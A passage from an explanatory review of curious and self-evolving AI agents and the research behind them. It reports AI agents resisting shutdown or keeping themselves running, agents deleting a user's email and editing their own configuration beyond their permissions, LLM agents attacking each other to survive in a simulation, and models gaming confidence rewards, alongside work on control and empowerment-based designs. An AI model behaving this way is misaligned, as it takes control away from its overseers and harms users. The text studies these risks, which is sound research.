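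In World 1, the built-in force brought the body close to the food. The controllers could have used their sensors to steer the rest of the way, but selection favoured a nearly constant backward push. This kept the body too slow for its heading to change, so the push always pointed in the same direction. The push and the built-in force together held the body just inside the food region. A constant push without sensor input worked equally well. A hand-built steering controller did better, so selection had produced a trick that was easier to find than steering.

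In World 2, the food moved while the rough estimate stayed out of date, so a constant push was no longer enough. Controllers with only twenty parameters evolved to use a sensor that showed the direction of nearby food. Their time near food rose from 3.4% to 68.4%, 74.0% and 85.6% in the three runs, compared with 40.5% for the best blind push and 67.4% for a hand-built controller.

In World 3, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the food sensor after 50 lifetimes. Populations that could no longer mutate steered away from the food and spent less than 1 percent of their time near it. Populations that kept mutating also collapsed at first, but recovered to above 0.405 in all three runs. They recovered less reliably when mutation size was fixed instead of inherited. In another test, the food moved to a source that had previously been useless. The populations that kept mutating reached 0.802,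 0.540 and 0.715, compared with 0.433, 0.173 and 0.198 for those that could not.

These results show that freezing an agent is not always the safe choice, because a frozen agent keeps doing what it learned even after that behaviour stops working. An agent that keeps learning can replace the old behaviour, but it could also drop a safety rule if breaking the rule helped it persist. According to Shkolnikov, the experiment implies this risk but does not demonstrate it.

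The experiment has important limits, most of which Shkolnikov points out. No controller received a reward, but the rule that food prolongs life still determined which controllers spread. Selection acted on a population, and no single controller learned anything or was shown to preserve itself. The controllers could not plan, and nobody tried to switch them off. Three runs per condition, all with the same kind of simulated body, are too few to show how reliably such populations recover.

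### Language-model agents that change themselves

*Self-evolving agents* are built on language models and use experience to update their own weights, memory, tools or working procedures. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these updates make the agents less safe. The table shows some of its results, along with a figure reported in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) for a computer-use agent.

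| What changed | What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, through training on computer tasks | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory, through three rounds of coding tasks | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow, through 20 rounds of optimisation | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The fall in refusals in the memory test overstates the harm, because an agent that doesn't refuse may still fail to do what the user asked. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought the refusal rate back to 66.9 percent.

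Shao and colleagues also had agents make a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it where security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5 percent of these cases were unsafe. The test had no comparison group of agents that did not make tools, so it shows that the problem is common but not whether self-evolution made it worse.

The agent closest to choosing its own experience was Absolute Zero, a system in which a language model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. It became gradually less safe over 200 training steps, even though researchers found nothing explicitly harmful in those problems. Extra safety training raised its rate of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, which was still below the rate before it began training on its own problems.

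Drift can also be sudden. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved safely for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60. The researchers tested it with only ten questions at a time, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the agent's logs support this explanation.

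*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns about slower losses that are easy to miss. If each round of learning removes 1 percent of an agent's remaining safe behaviour, about 40 percent is gone after 50 rounds. This is only a calculation, and the refund example suggests that real agents may not lose safety at a steady rate.

Even a memory of only harmless tasks can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models a memory of these tasks in a simulated household, then gave them harmful instructions. The models' weights did not change, but all seven followed more of the harmful instructions with the memory than without it. The rate rose from 21.2 to 29.0 percent for GPT-4o, and from 30.1 to 39.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the agents added to their memory as they worked,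 the rate rose early and never returned to its starting level.

Longer input was not the main cause of the increase in unsafe behaviour, because extra instructions of the same length had much less effect. The memories described how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. However, some of the increase came from greater competence. In about a quarter of the GPT-4o household cases that Zhao and colleagues examined, the memory had mainly fixed formatting errors that used to stop the agent from finishing. Storing refusals in memory as well reduced the unsafe behaviour but also led agents to refuse harmless requests.

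More recent models have similar problems. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants built on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. One assistant built a tool that left private details visible unless someone asked it to hide them. Assistants that had changed themselves failed safety checks in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent), compared with 833 (24 percent) for unchanged copies.

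The paper's headline comparison, 43.9 percent against zero, comes from a search for cases where only the changed agent failed. Even the fairer figures come from tasks that Das and colleagues revised to provoke failures. Those figures are good evidence that self-evolution increased the risk, but they don't show how often such agents fail in ordinary use.

Checking each update before the agent saves it can reduce harmful updates, but it can also make the agent miss improvements. In experiments reported in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut harmful updates from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, while missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5 percent. The checks' results matched the agents' later performance on new tasks only about 56 percent of the time.

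Nearly all of these agents had external tasks, and most learned from feedback on their performance. The results therefore show what can happen when an agent keeps changing, but not whether curiosity or empowerment would make the drift better or worse. A curious agent would have more freedom to choose its experience, and its designer would have less control over what it learned.

### Is unpredictability built in?

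Some researchers want to build agents that never run out of new things to do. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner et al., 2026) calls a system *open-ended* if its outputs remain both novel and learnable. They are novel if an observer who stops watching at any point will find some later outputs harder and harder to predict. They are learnable if watching for longer improves the observer's predictions.

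Sheth and colleagues argue that such a system is unpredictable by design. Someone who tests it before release and then stops watching is the observer in the definition of open-endedness. Some of the system's later outputs will be harder to predict than those the tester had in mind, so the tester can't be sure they will all be safe. A fully predictable system would no longer be open-ended. A conventional agent with a fixed reward is easier to anticipate, because people can at least expect it to favour behaviour that scores well.

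This is a strong argument against relying on a single test before release, but people may be able to predict whether an agent will cause harm even when they can't predict what it will do. A robot that composes a new tune every day might surprise its owner forever without endangering anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a loss of alignment with human values. Many curious agents also aren't open-ended in this sense. A robot rewarded for information gain eventually runs out of things to learn in a house that never changes. And if an agent's outputs are learnable, people who keep testing it after release should get better at predicting them.

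People can also limit harm without predicting behaviour. A household robot can't turn on a stove whose power is locked off, whatever it tries. Shkolnikov proposes a similar arrangement for software agents, where the learning part can influence what the agent attempts, but a separate system controls which actions go ahead and the agent can't extend its own permissions. Sheth and colleagues agree that restricting an agent's real-world actions can reduce risk while researchers develop better oversight.

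They also describe an incident that shows why these limits should be outside the part of the agent that changes. An agent running on OpenClaw was managing a user's email, with an instruction to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and lost the instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. If the mail server had required confirmation for every deletion, it would have blocked the agent even after the instruction was lost.

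Permissions block only the harms that someone thought of, however, and actions that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. A robot that is allowed to move chairs and open windows could leave a chair under an open window in a child's bedroom. Tighter permissions would prevent more accidents but would also leave an open-ended agent with less to discover.

The restrictions also have to cover the agent's own settings. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the resulting change in its behaviour for two weeks. An agent rewarded for empowerment would have a direct reason to edit its list of permissions, because each new permission could give it more options.

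## What language-model agents do without a task or an outside reward

Language models seem useful for studying what a capable agent does when nobody gives it a goal, because they can plan, use tools and describe what they are doing. But no language model is a pure case of an agent without external reward. Each one first learned to predict a vast amount of human writing, and its developer usually then trained it with rewards for following instructions or solving problems. If a model tries to survive in a simulation, the cause could be the situation, the later training, or the many stories in which characters do the same.

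Three kinds of experiment bear on the question, and each leaves a different gap:

| Experiment | Reward during the experiment | Do the weights change? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving an agent without a task | None | No | An intrinsic reward that could drive the behaviour |
| Training a model on scores it computes itself | The model's confidence, or the difficulty of problems it sets itself | Yes | A world with resources, people and an off switch |
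| Telling an agent with an ordinary task to stop | None, though earlier training used external reward | No | An agent without a task |

### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, researchers at MIT gave an agent called Eko a simulated body on an island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen copies, all running on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, each spent thirty hours there alone. A program sent the message "Begin" and asked the model to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour the program reset the island and cleared the model's working memory, but the agent kept its notes.

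The agents stacked towers, climbed hills, laid out pictures in cubes, made up versions of basketball and bowling, and ran experiments on the island's physics. They soon diverged in what they did. Eight of them reached the highest point on the island, while one drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions and never stepped onto a raised platform. Some agents also rested, answering each request to continue with a single dot.

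The agents learned useful things along the way. The researchers later gave each agent an hour to build as many five-block towers as possible. Eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of the thirteen new agents. To build more than two, an agent had to know that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two.

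Six agents discovered that they could throw a block much higher in mid-jump, which the simulator's builders had not known. This matters for safety because a designer who tries to list everything a household robot could do may miss something that the robot will find. The agents also wrote down false conclusions. One wrote that stacking blocks was unreliable, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted the note.

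It is unclear how much of this the agents came up with themselves. A file in the workspace described Eko as naturally curious and easily bored, and Eko's instructions included a warning not to waste time in an endless loop of replies. These are strong hints to keep busy and try new things. The researchers also ran five agents without this file and with shorter instructions. This is a fairer test, but those agents used the same model, which had learned from human text what people do with blocks and balls.

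The paper argues that the agents can't simply have been replaying training examples, because the island was new to them and what they learned there improved their later performance. This argument is convincing as evidence that the agents learned, but much less convincing about how they chose their activities. Bowling, Christmas trees and the constellation Orion are all things people make or write about. An agent could learn new facts about an island while getting nearly all its ideas about what to do there from human culture.

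The island also had no other agents, no scarce supplies and no off switch. The agents did nothing that looked like power-seeking, but they had almost no opportunity to seek power.

Weaker models do less when left alone. An AI judge scored agents for playful behaviour over their first ten hours, and those running on Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as those on the smaller Haiku 4.5. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) instructed Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model that could read, write and list files, to set itself a task, solve it and save a summary. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising perfect and square numbers.

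Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are common exercises in a language model's training data. When the agent forgot to record that it had finished a task, it often set itself the same one again. It explored its files only when its instructions encouraged this, and then often got stuck rereading the same ones. The researchers describe these behaviors but don't count how often they occurred.

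The agent had instructions to be curious, but a real novelty reward would have shrunk each time it read the same file and pushed it towards something else. These experiments are therefore good evidence of a language model's habits when it has no task, but they provide little evidence of what an agent would do if its weights kept changing to earn more novelty or more options.

### Would they kill to survive?

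Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents compete for food. Each agent lived on a 30 by 30 grid and saw only the squares around it. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying put used 1, while a food source supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. It could also share energy, use 150 units to create offspring, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

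Nobody told the agents to survive or reproduce, but when food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o mini reproduced so often that their numbers grew exponentially. The researchers then ran two harsher tests on eight models from 2024 and 2025.

In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. The researchers ran it with their standard instructions and again with one added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In the other test, they told a single agent to collect treasure within 20 steps. The path to the treasure was either safe or led through poison that, according to the instructions, would soon kill the agent. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model attacked, shared energy or followed the instruction to fetch the treasure.

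| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" | Shared | Shared, "game" | Treasure, safe path | Treasure, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
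| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials with the standard instructions and in one of six with the extra sentence. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 8 percent of the time.

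Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" because its aggression reflects genuine survival instincts rather than strategic play. The opposite reading is at least as natural, since energy and death worked the same way in both versions and an agent that valued its own survival would have had the same reason to attack in each. The extra sentence changed only the kind of story the model was continuing. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this reading less well, since it attacked in half the trials in both versions.

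The standard instructions also gave agents a story, telling them they could "attack and kill" others, listing their descendants, and asking for their thoughts and feelings at every step. Preliminary trials with milder words than "kill" gave similar results, but an agent will probably attack and reproduce sometimes if those are among the few actions it can choose. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival, and leave open whether the models had formed goals or were matching patterns.

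The treasure test is just as hard to interpret. Four models went for the treasure in only a third of the trials when the path led through poison. They may have put survival first or reasoned that a dead agent can't collect treasure. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro headed into the poison every time. The study's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive also goes beyond its data, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent test.

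Such behaviour can be harmful even if it is imitation. If a household robot takes another machine's charger because desperate characters in stories do such things, the other machine still loses its charger. But the cause affects when we should expect the behaviour. It should depend heavily on how the robot's instructions describe the situation if the robot is imitating stories, whereas it should depend on the robot's battery level if the robot has a homeostatic reward.

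### Reward for being confident

None of these agents was trained to increase an intrinsic reward. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, using a method called Intuitor that rewards a model for its own confidence.

A language model writes one token at a time, each of them a word or part of a word. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Self-certainty* measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

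self-certainty = average over the answer of [−(1/V) × Σ log(V × p)]

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, p is the probability of each one, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only four tokens, self-certainty is 0 if each has a probability of 25 percent. If one has 70 percent and the others have 10 percent each, it is about 0.6 bits. If one has 97 percent and the others have 1 percent each, it is about 3 bits. Self-certainty doesn't depend on whether the favoured token is correct.

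Self-certainty is an intrinsic reward by the test of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues because it depends on the policy, so the same answer earns more once the model has become surer of it. But it encourages nearly the opposite behavior from path occupancy, which rewards varied actions. A language model's actions are its tokens, and self-certainty rewards the model for concentrating probability on a few of them.

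Intuitor works as follows:

1. Give the model a problem and have it write several answers, seven in the main experiments.
2. Calculate the self-certainty of each answer.
3. Adjust the weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.
4. Repeat with new problems.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained small models on 7,500 mathematics problems without showing them the correct answers, using each model's own confidence as the reward. A model with 3 billion weights improved from 67.3 to 79.2 percent on a test of school mathematics, compared with 82.6 percent when correct answers were the reward. On a programming test, the confidence-trained model rose from 9.3 to 15.3 percent, while the one trained with correct answers fell slightly.

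Some of the gains probably came from abilities the models already had. A smaller model started at 0.2 percent on the school mathematics test because it mostly produced repetitive nonsense when asked questions in a chat format. After confidence training, it scored 71.1 percent. The training probably taught it to answer properly, since it is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from its own confidence.

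Zhao, Kang and colleagues also tried calculating confidence with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to raise its score by adding a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the scorer was updated along with the model, and the researchers concluded that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation.

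### More confident and less often right

Longer training has since shown that updating the scorer is not enough to keep accuracy from collapsing. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty, a measure of its confidence, rose from 55 to 62, while its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 73 percent to zero. A Llama model with 3 billion weights also ended at zero accuracy.

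*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards of this type and found that all of them helped at first and then did harm. Rewarding an answer's total probability made answers far too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards for low entropy led to repetition, because a model can easily predict a phrase it has just written. Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

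The reason is clearest in majority voting, where the model answers the same problem many times and earns a reward whenever an answer matches the most common one. He and colleagues calculate that if each round of training reached its best possible policy, it would multiply the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for changing the model. With β at 1, an answer that starts with a 40 percent share would rise to 64, 83 and then 93 percent over three rounds. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction, whether or not the answer is right.

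When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the low-entropy rewards, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had initially preferred. Rewards like these can bring out knowledge a model already has, but they can't show when its answer is wrong.

An experiment in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) confirms that wrong majority answers cause the collapse. Training on majority answers collapsed as usual, but it stayed stable when the researchers removed the cases where the majority was wrong. Finding those cases required knowing the right answers, so the fix needs the outside checker that the method was supposed to replace.

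In the worst cases, a model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026), this can happen because all the problems share the model's weights. When a model trains on N problems, the weights that matter for only one problem receive 1/N of the training signal, while a general tendency, such as answering "1", receives the signal from all of them. With more problems, the individual answers take longer to settle, so the shared tendency has more time to grow and override them.

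This would explain why He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 problems or fewer but consistently saw it with 512 or more. In Ding's simplified model, doubling the strength of the shared influence cuts the safe number of problems to roughly a quarter. In a small neural network, removing the shared influence prevented the collapse and restoring it caused the collapse. Rewarding the network for giving a balanced mix of answers worked less well, because the collapse moved to a different shared pattern.

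Better reward formulas can help. Lu and colleagues rank the tokens in each answer by confidence and compare answers at ten levels of that ranking. An answer earns a reward only if, when compared with each of the others in turn, it is more confident at eight or more levels against at least three quarters of them, so a few very confident passages are not enough. In one comparison, accuracy fell 0.7 percentage points from its peak by the end of training, while Intuitor's fell 7 points. As in most of this research, the tests used small models and mathematics or science problems, and those in which a model adapted to unlabelled test questions lasted only 80 steps.

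These failures are more serious for an agent that never stops learning. A developer who trains a model and then freezes it can keep the version that did best on problems with known answers. A continual learner has no final version to choose, and its reward won't show when its performance starts to decline, so the decline can go unnoticed unless someone keeps checking the agent against outside evidence.

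Overconfidence could also weaken a safeguard. Mentee, the agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, asks for help less often as it learns more. A robot rewarded for its own confidence might ask less often without having learned anything. The experiments don't show that such a robot would seek power or resist being stopped, because the models only answered questions. They also don't show that curiosity or empowerment would collapse in the same way, because both depend on what happens in the world, whereas a model can raise its confidence without any contact with the world.

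### Problems the model sets itself

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own problems but kept an outside checker. Each problem consists of a short computer program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to work out a missing input or output from the other two parts, or a missing program from several input-output pairs and a short description. A Python interpreter runs the code to check the answer.

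The model earns 1 point for a correct solution. Its reward for setting a problem depends on how often it then solves that problem:

reward for setting = 1 − success rate, or 0 if it always or never succeeds

The model earns 0.875 points for setting a problem that it solves once in eight attempts, and only 0.125 for one that it solves seven times. Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe this as favouring problems of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for the hardest problems that the model can sometimes solve.

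The reward for setting problems is intrinsic and works somewhat like curiosity. As the model improves, old problems bring less reward, which encourages it to set harder ones. The reward for solving them is external because Python determines the right answer independently of the model, so He and colleagues classify the whole system as external. They argue that its reward should not degrade as confidence rewards do, since Python's checks don't become less reliable as the model improves.

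The noisy television could have been a problem here too. A program that tosses a fair coin would have a success rate of about one half forever, so the model could keep earning half a point by setting it as a task. The researchers ran each program twice and rejected it if the outputs differed. They did this to keep checking simple, but it also removes most of the reward for noise. A coin-tossing program would still pass half the time, when its two tosses match.

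The training started from one trivial example program and used no human-written problems. It raised the average score of a model with 7 billion weights from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on mathematics tests. Similar models that other researchers had trained on programming problems chosen by people gained less than 1 percentage point in mathematics.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues also found that a version built on Llama 3.1 8B occasionally produced concerning chains of thought. They called this an "uh-oh moment" and printed one example as a warning that such systems need safety training. The example is weak evidence about motives, because the model could have picked up menacing language from stories about machines. The example alone also doesn't show whether setting its own problems made the model more likely to use such language. The gradual loss of safety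 that Shao and colleagues measured in Absolute Zero is more worrying, because they compared the same system at different stages of training.

A Python interpreter can check whether an answer is correct, but not whether the skill used to produce it is safe for an agent to have. Most of what a household robot does has no such checker. For example, no program can run the robot's plan for moving a bookcase and determine whether a child would be standing behind it.

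### Agents with a task to finish

Ordinary language-model agents, which have tasks and were trained with external rewards, are a useful comparison. Several groups, including Schlatter and colleagues (2026), have tested whether these agents resist shutdown. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into records of software work and had a model continue from there. The model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its real operator.

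Seven models each received six differently worded requests at ten points in each of 150 pieces of work, for a total of 63,000 trials. They failed to comply in 0.8 percent of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 percent on recorded conversations with real developers. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

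The models usually complied less when they had no signature to check. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's noncompliance rate rose to 47.5 percent, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 percent. This doesn't necessarily mean the models were protecting themselves, because a model that can't tell who sent a request has some reason to ignore it. An outsider could use a fake request to interrupt its work. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake requests in files the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 trials, while Qwen never did.

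Some models kept working even after confirming that a request was genuine, and the reasons they gave were often about the task. In about a quarter of the non-compliant replies in the developer conversations, the model put the task first, and in others it mentioned that the work was nearly finished. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour, but another result also suggests that the task played a part. On all three sets of work, models were most likely to comply when they were told in the request that the task had been cancelled.

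This fits instrumental self-preservation better than a survival instinct, because an agent that keeps running only to finish a job has no reason to continue once there is no job. It also suggests how an intrinsically motivated agent could be harder to stop. Such an agent has no task for its owner to cancel, and if it is rewarded for information or options, it may always have more to gain by continuing. These tests can't show whether it would resist being stopped, since none of the models was pursuing such a reward.

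External reward can also produce behaviour that looks like curiosity. The evaluator METR found in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed driven mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. A tester could distinguish curiosity from reward-seeking by revealing the scoring rules and watching what the agents did. A curious agent would turn to something else it didn't know, while an agent seeking a higher score would start using the rules.

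## Designs meant to keep such agents under human direction

An agent driven only by curiosity or empowerment has no task for its owner to cancel. To keep people in charge, designers can try rewarding the agent for leaving people with more options, turning people's instructions into drives, or training the agent to have no preference about how long it runs. Researchers have tried all three, mostly in very small simulated worlds.

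### Rewarding people's options

In the earlier house keys example, a robot rewarded for its own empowerment has no reason to copy its owner's keys rather than take them. If it were rewarded for the owner's empowerment instead, taking the keys would lower its reward by 1 bit. The robot also wouldn't have to work out what the owner wants, which is hard because people's goals change and their behaviour is ambiguous evidence of those goals.

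Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace empowerment with a measure tied more closely to goals. A goal is any outcome a person might want, such as being in the garden. For each goal, the robot estimates the probability V that the person would achieve it if they tried:

human power = log₂ (Σ V^ζ)

The sum runs over all possible goals, and ζ is 2 in their experiment. An owner who can reliably choose between two rooms has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power, the same as under empowerment. Suppose instead that the owner has two choices, and each leads at random to one of two rooms, with four different rooms in all. The owner can then reach each of four goals with a probability of one half, so the owner's power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The robot therefore has a reason to make the results of people's choices more reliable.

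When the robot estimates V, it assumes that people make mistakes, follow habits, and plan for the worst thing it might do. Because they plan for the worst, the robot can raise their power by ruling out some of its own actions. For example, it could label a button "vacuum the hall" and commit to doing so whenever someone presses it. The reward leads the robot to follow orders because each order it reliably carries out gives the person one more goal they can achieve.

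The maximisation is "soft", meaning that the robot favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always choose the top one. Heitzig and Potham chose this because their measure might leave out something important about power, and an agent that always sought the highest score might sacrifice it.

With several people, the robot loses 2^(−ξ × power) points for each of them, before a further adjustment that doesn't change the ranking. With ξ at 1, it loses half a point for a person with 1 bit of power and a full point for a person with none. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, for a total loss of 1 point. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, it loses a full point for that person alone, so no increase in the other's power can make up for this.

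*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives a similar formula from explicit conditions, one of which is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the score. It also proves that ξ must be at least log₂(k + 1) to protect one person's last choice against any gains to k others who start with 1 bit each. With ξ at 1 and three people in the house, the robot could still score higher by taking one person's last choice if this gave the other two more than four options each. Protecting one person against gains to 1,000 others would require a ξ of about 10. The formula also gives a higher score when power stays steady over time, so a large gain next year does not easily make up for a loss this year.

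The two papers predict many kinds of behaviour, but the evidence for them varies:

| Behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fetches a key, unlocks a door and moves out of the person's way | Simulation, in all five training runs |
| Offers a manageable number of options | Proof in a simple model |
| Asks for confirmation, then obeys | Proof in a simple model |
| Commits in advance to how it will respond | Proof in a simple model |
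| Usually allows people to pause it, but not to destroy it | Proof in a simple model, for most settings |
| Follows social norms and shares resources evenly | Argument only |
| Gains more power than it gives people, or misleads them about each other | Argument only |

In the simulation, the robot did not know that the person wanted to reach a particular square behind a locked door. Every open square counted as a possible goal, so opening the door raised the person's power whichever square they wanted. This demonstrates well that the robot can be useful without guessing the person's goal, but the simulated world was tiny and contained only one person.

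Suppose a person chooses wrongly one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 percent. The formula in *A Fair Objective* gives the person's goal a value of 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. The robot would therefore ask once and then obey.

The results on accepting correction are less reassuring. For most settings of the model, the robot disables the button that would destroy it, because the owner can achieve more with its help and destroying it would end that help for good. The robot may also disable the pause button if it expects people to press the button often or believes they depend heavily on its help. This is instrumental self-preservation again, but here it serves people's power. An owner who wanted to scrap the robot would lose the kind of choice that the reward was meant to protect.

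### When helping one person harms another

A robot designed to help only its owner can reduce other people's options. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using grids of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a bystander each walked towards a goal that moved whenever they reached it. One kind of assistant was rewarded for the user's empowerment over three steps, and another for helping the user reach a goal it had inferred. Neither reward took the bystander into account.

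The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if its effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 layouts for each level of ability.

| What the assistant could do | Reward for the user's empowerment | Reward for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
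| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. They suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise, whereas the empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. In other layouts, an assistant stayed on the bystander's goal or left the bystander trapped in a corner. The trapped bystander is a less clear case of harm. The comparison is with a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box by accident, so merely failing to help counts as disempowerment.

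The best remedy tested was to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In a further 110 layouts, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and did not change it significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

A plain sum still allows the assistant to take 2 bits from a bystander if the user gains 3. The formula in *A Fair Objective* would count the bystander's loss more heavily when the bystander already has little power, but Yang and colleagues did not test such a formula. Both formulas require the assistant to know who is present and what they can do, so a household robot might protect everyone in the room but still block the path of a neighbour it has never seen.

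### Turning a person's purpose into a drive

Robots in the PILLAR-Robots project set their own goals, which may have nothing to do with what their users want. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, add human purposes to the drives that such a robot already has, such as curiosity and its homeostatic needs. Three language models do the translation:

1. The first discusses the request with the user until the user agrees that the robot has understood it.
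2. The second breaks the purpose down into missions, such as "red apple on the right side", and gives each a weight.
3. The third writes a formula for each mission's drive, which should fall to zero only when the robot has completed the mission.

The drive for the apple is max(0, 0.5 − x), where x is the apple's position across the table. The drive is 0.3 when x is 0.2, and zero when x is 0.5 or more. Like a battery target, this drive can be fully satisfied, so the robot gains nothing by moving the apple past 0.5. However, the formula doesn't account for the edge of the table, so an apple that fell off the right-hand side would also bring the drive to zero.

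The robot has a separate drive to keep seeking clarification until it has a coherent account of what the user wants. This is promising because a robot driven only by curiosity has no reason to ask what its owner meant. It also differs from coupling a robot's drives to someone else's needs, which can make the robot help without being asked.

To test the dialogue, the researchers wrote 45 vague requests for three jobs: arranging apples, sorting cylinders and stacking cylinders. They scored how closely the robot's final description of each job matched an ideal one, from 0 for unrelated meaning to 1 for identical meaning. The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. After a dialogue, the descriptions scored consistently high, with or without a picture from the user. A picture reduced the average number of rounds of dialogue from 4.5 to 3.

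Understanding the words did not always lead to the right drives. An expert judged the formulas for the stacking job invalid in 6 of 15 cases, mainly because the descriptions were still ambiguous. Repeated runs on an ambiguous description often produced different formulas, and Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues suggest treating such disagreement as a sign that the robot should ask more questions.

The researchers then tested the whole system in simulation and on a physical robot. The robot's job was to put a red cylinder in a box, and to press a green button if the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials, the robot consistently succeeded in three or four steps, close to the minimum possible. This shows that the drives can direct a robot towards a simple job, but the test did not include an urgent need that competed with the job or a person trying to stop the robot.

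Competition between drives could be a serious weakness. When the battery is nearly flat, the need to charge could outweigh the drive to ask for clarification, as it outweighed the penalty for coming too close to people in the earlier homeostatic example. If the owner cancels the purpose, the robot's curiosity and need for charge may still give it reasons to keep running.

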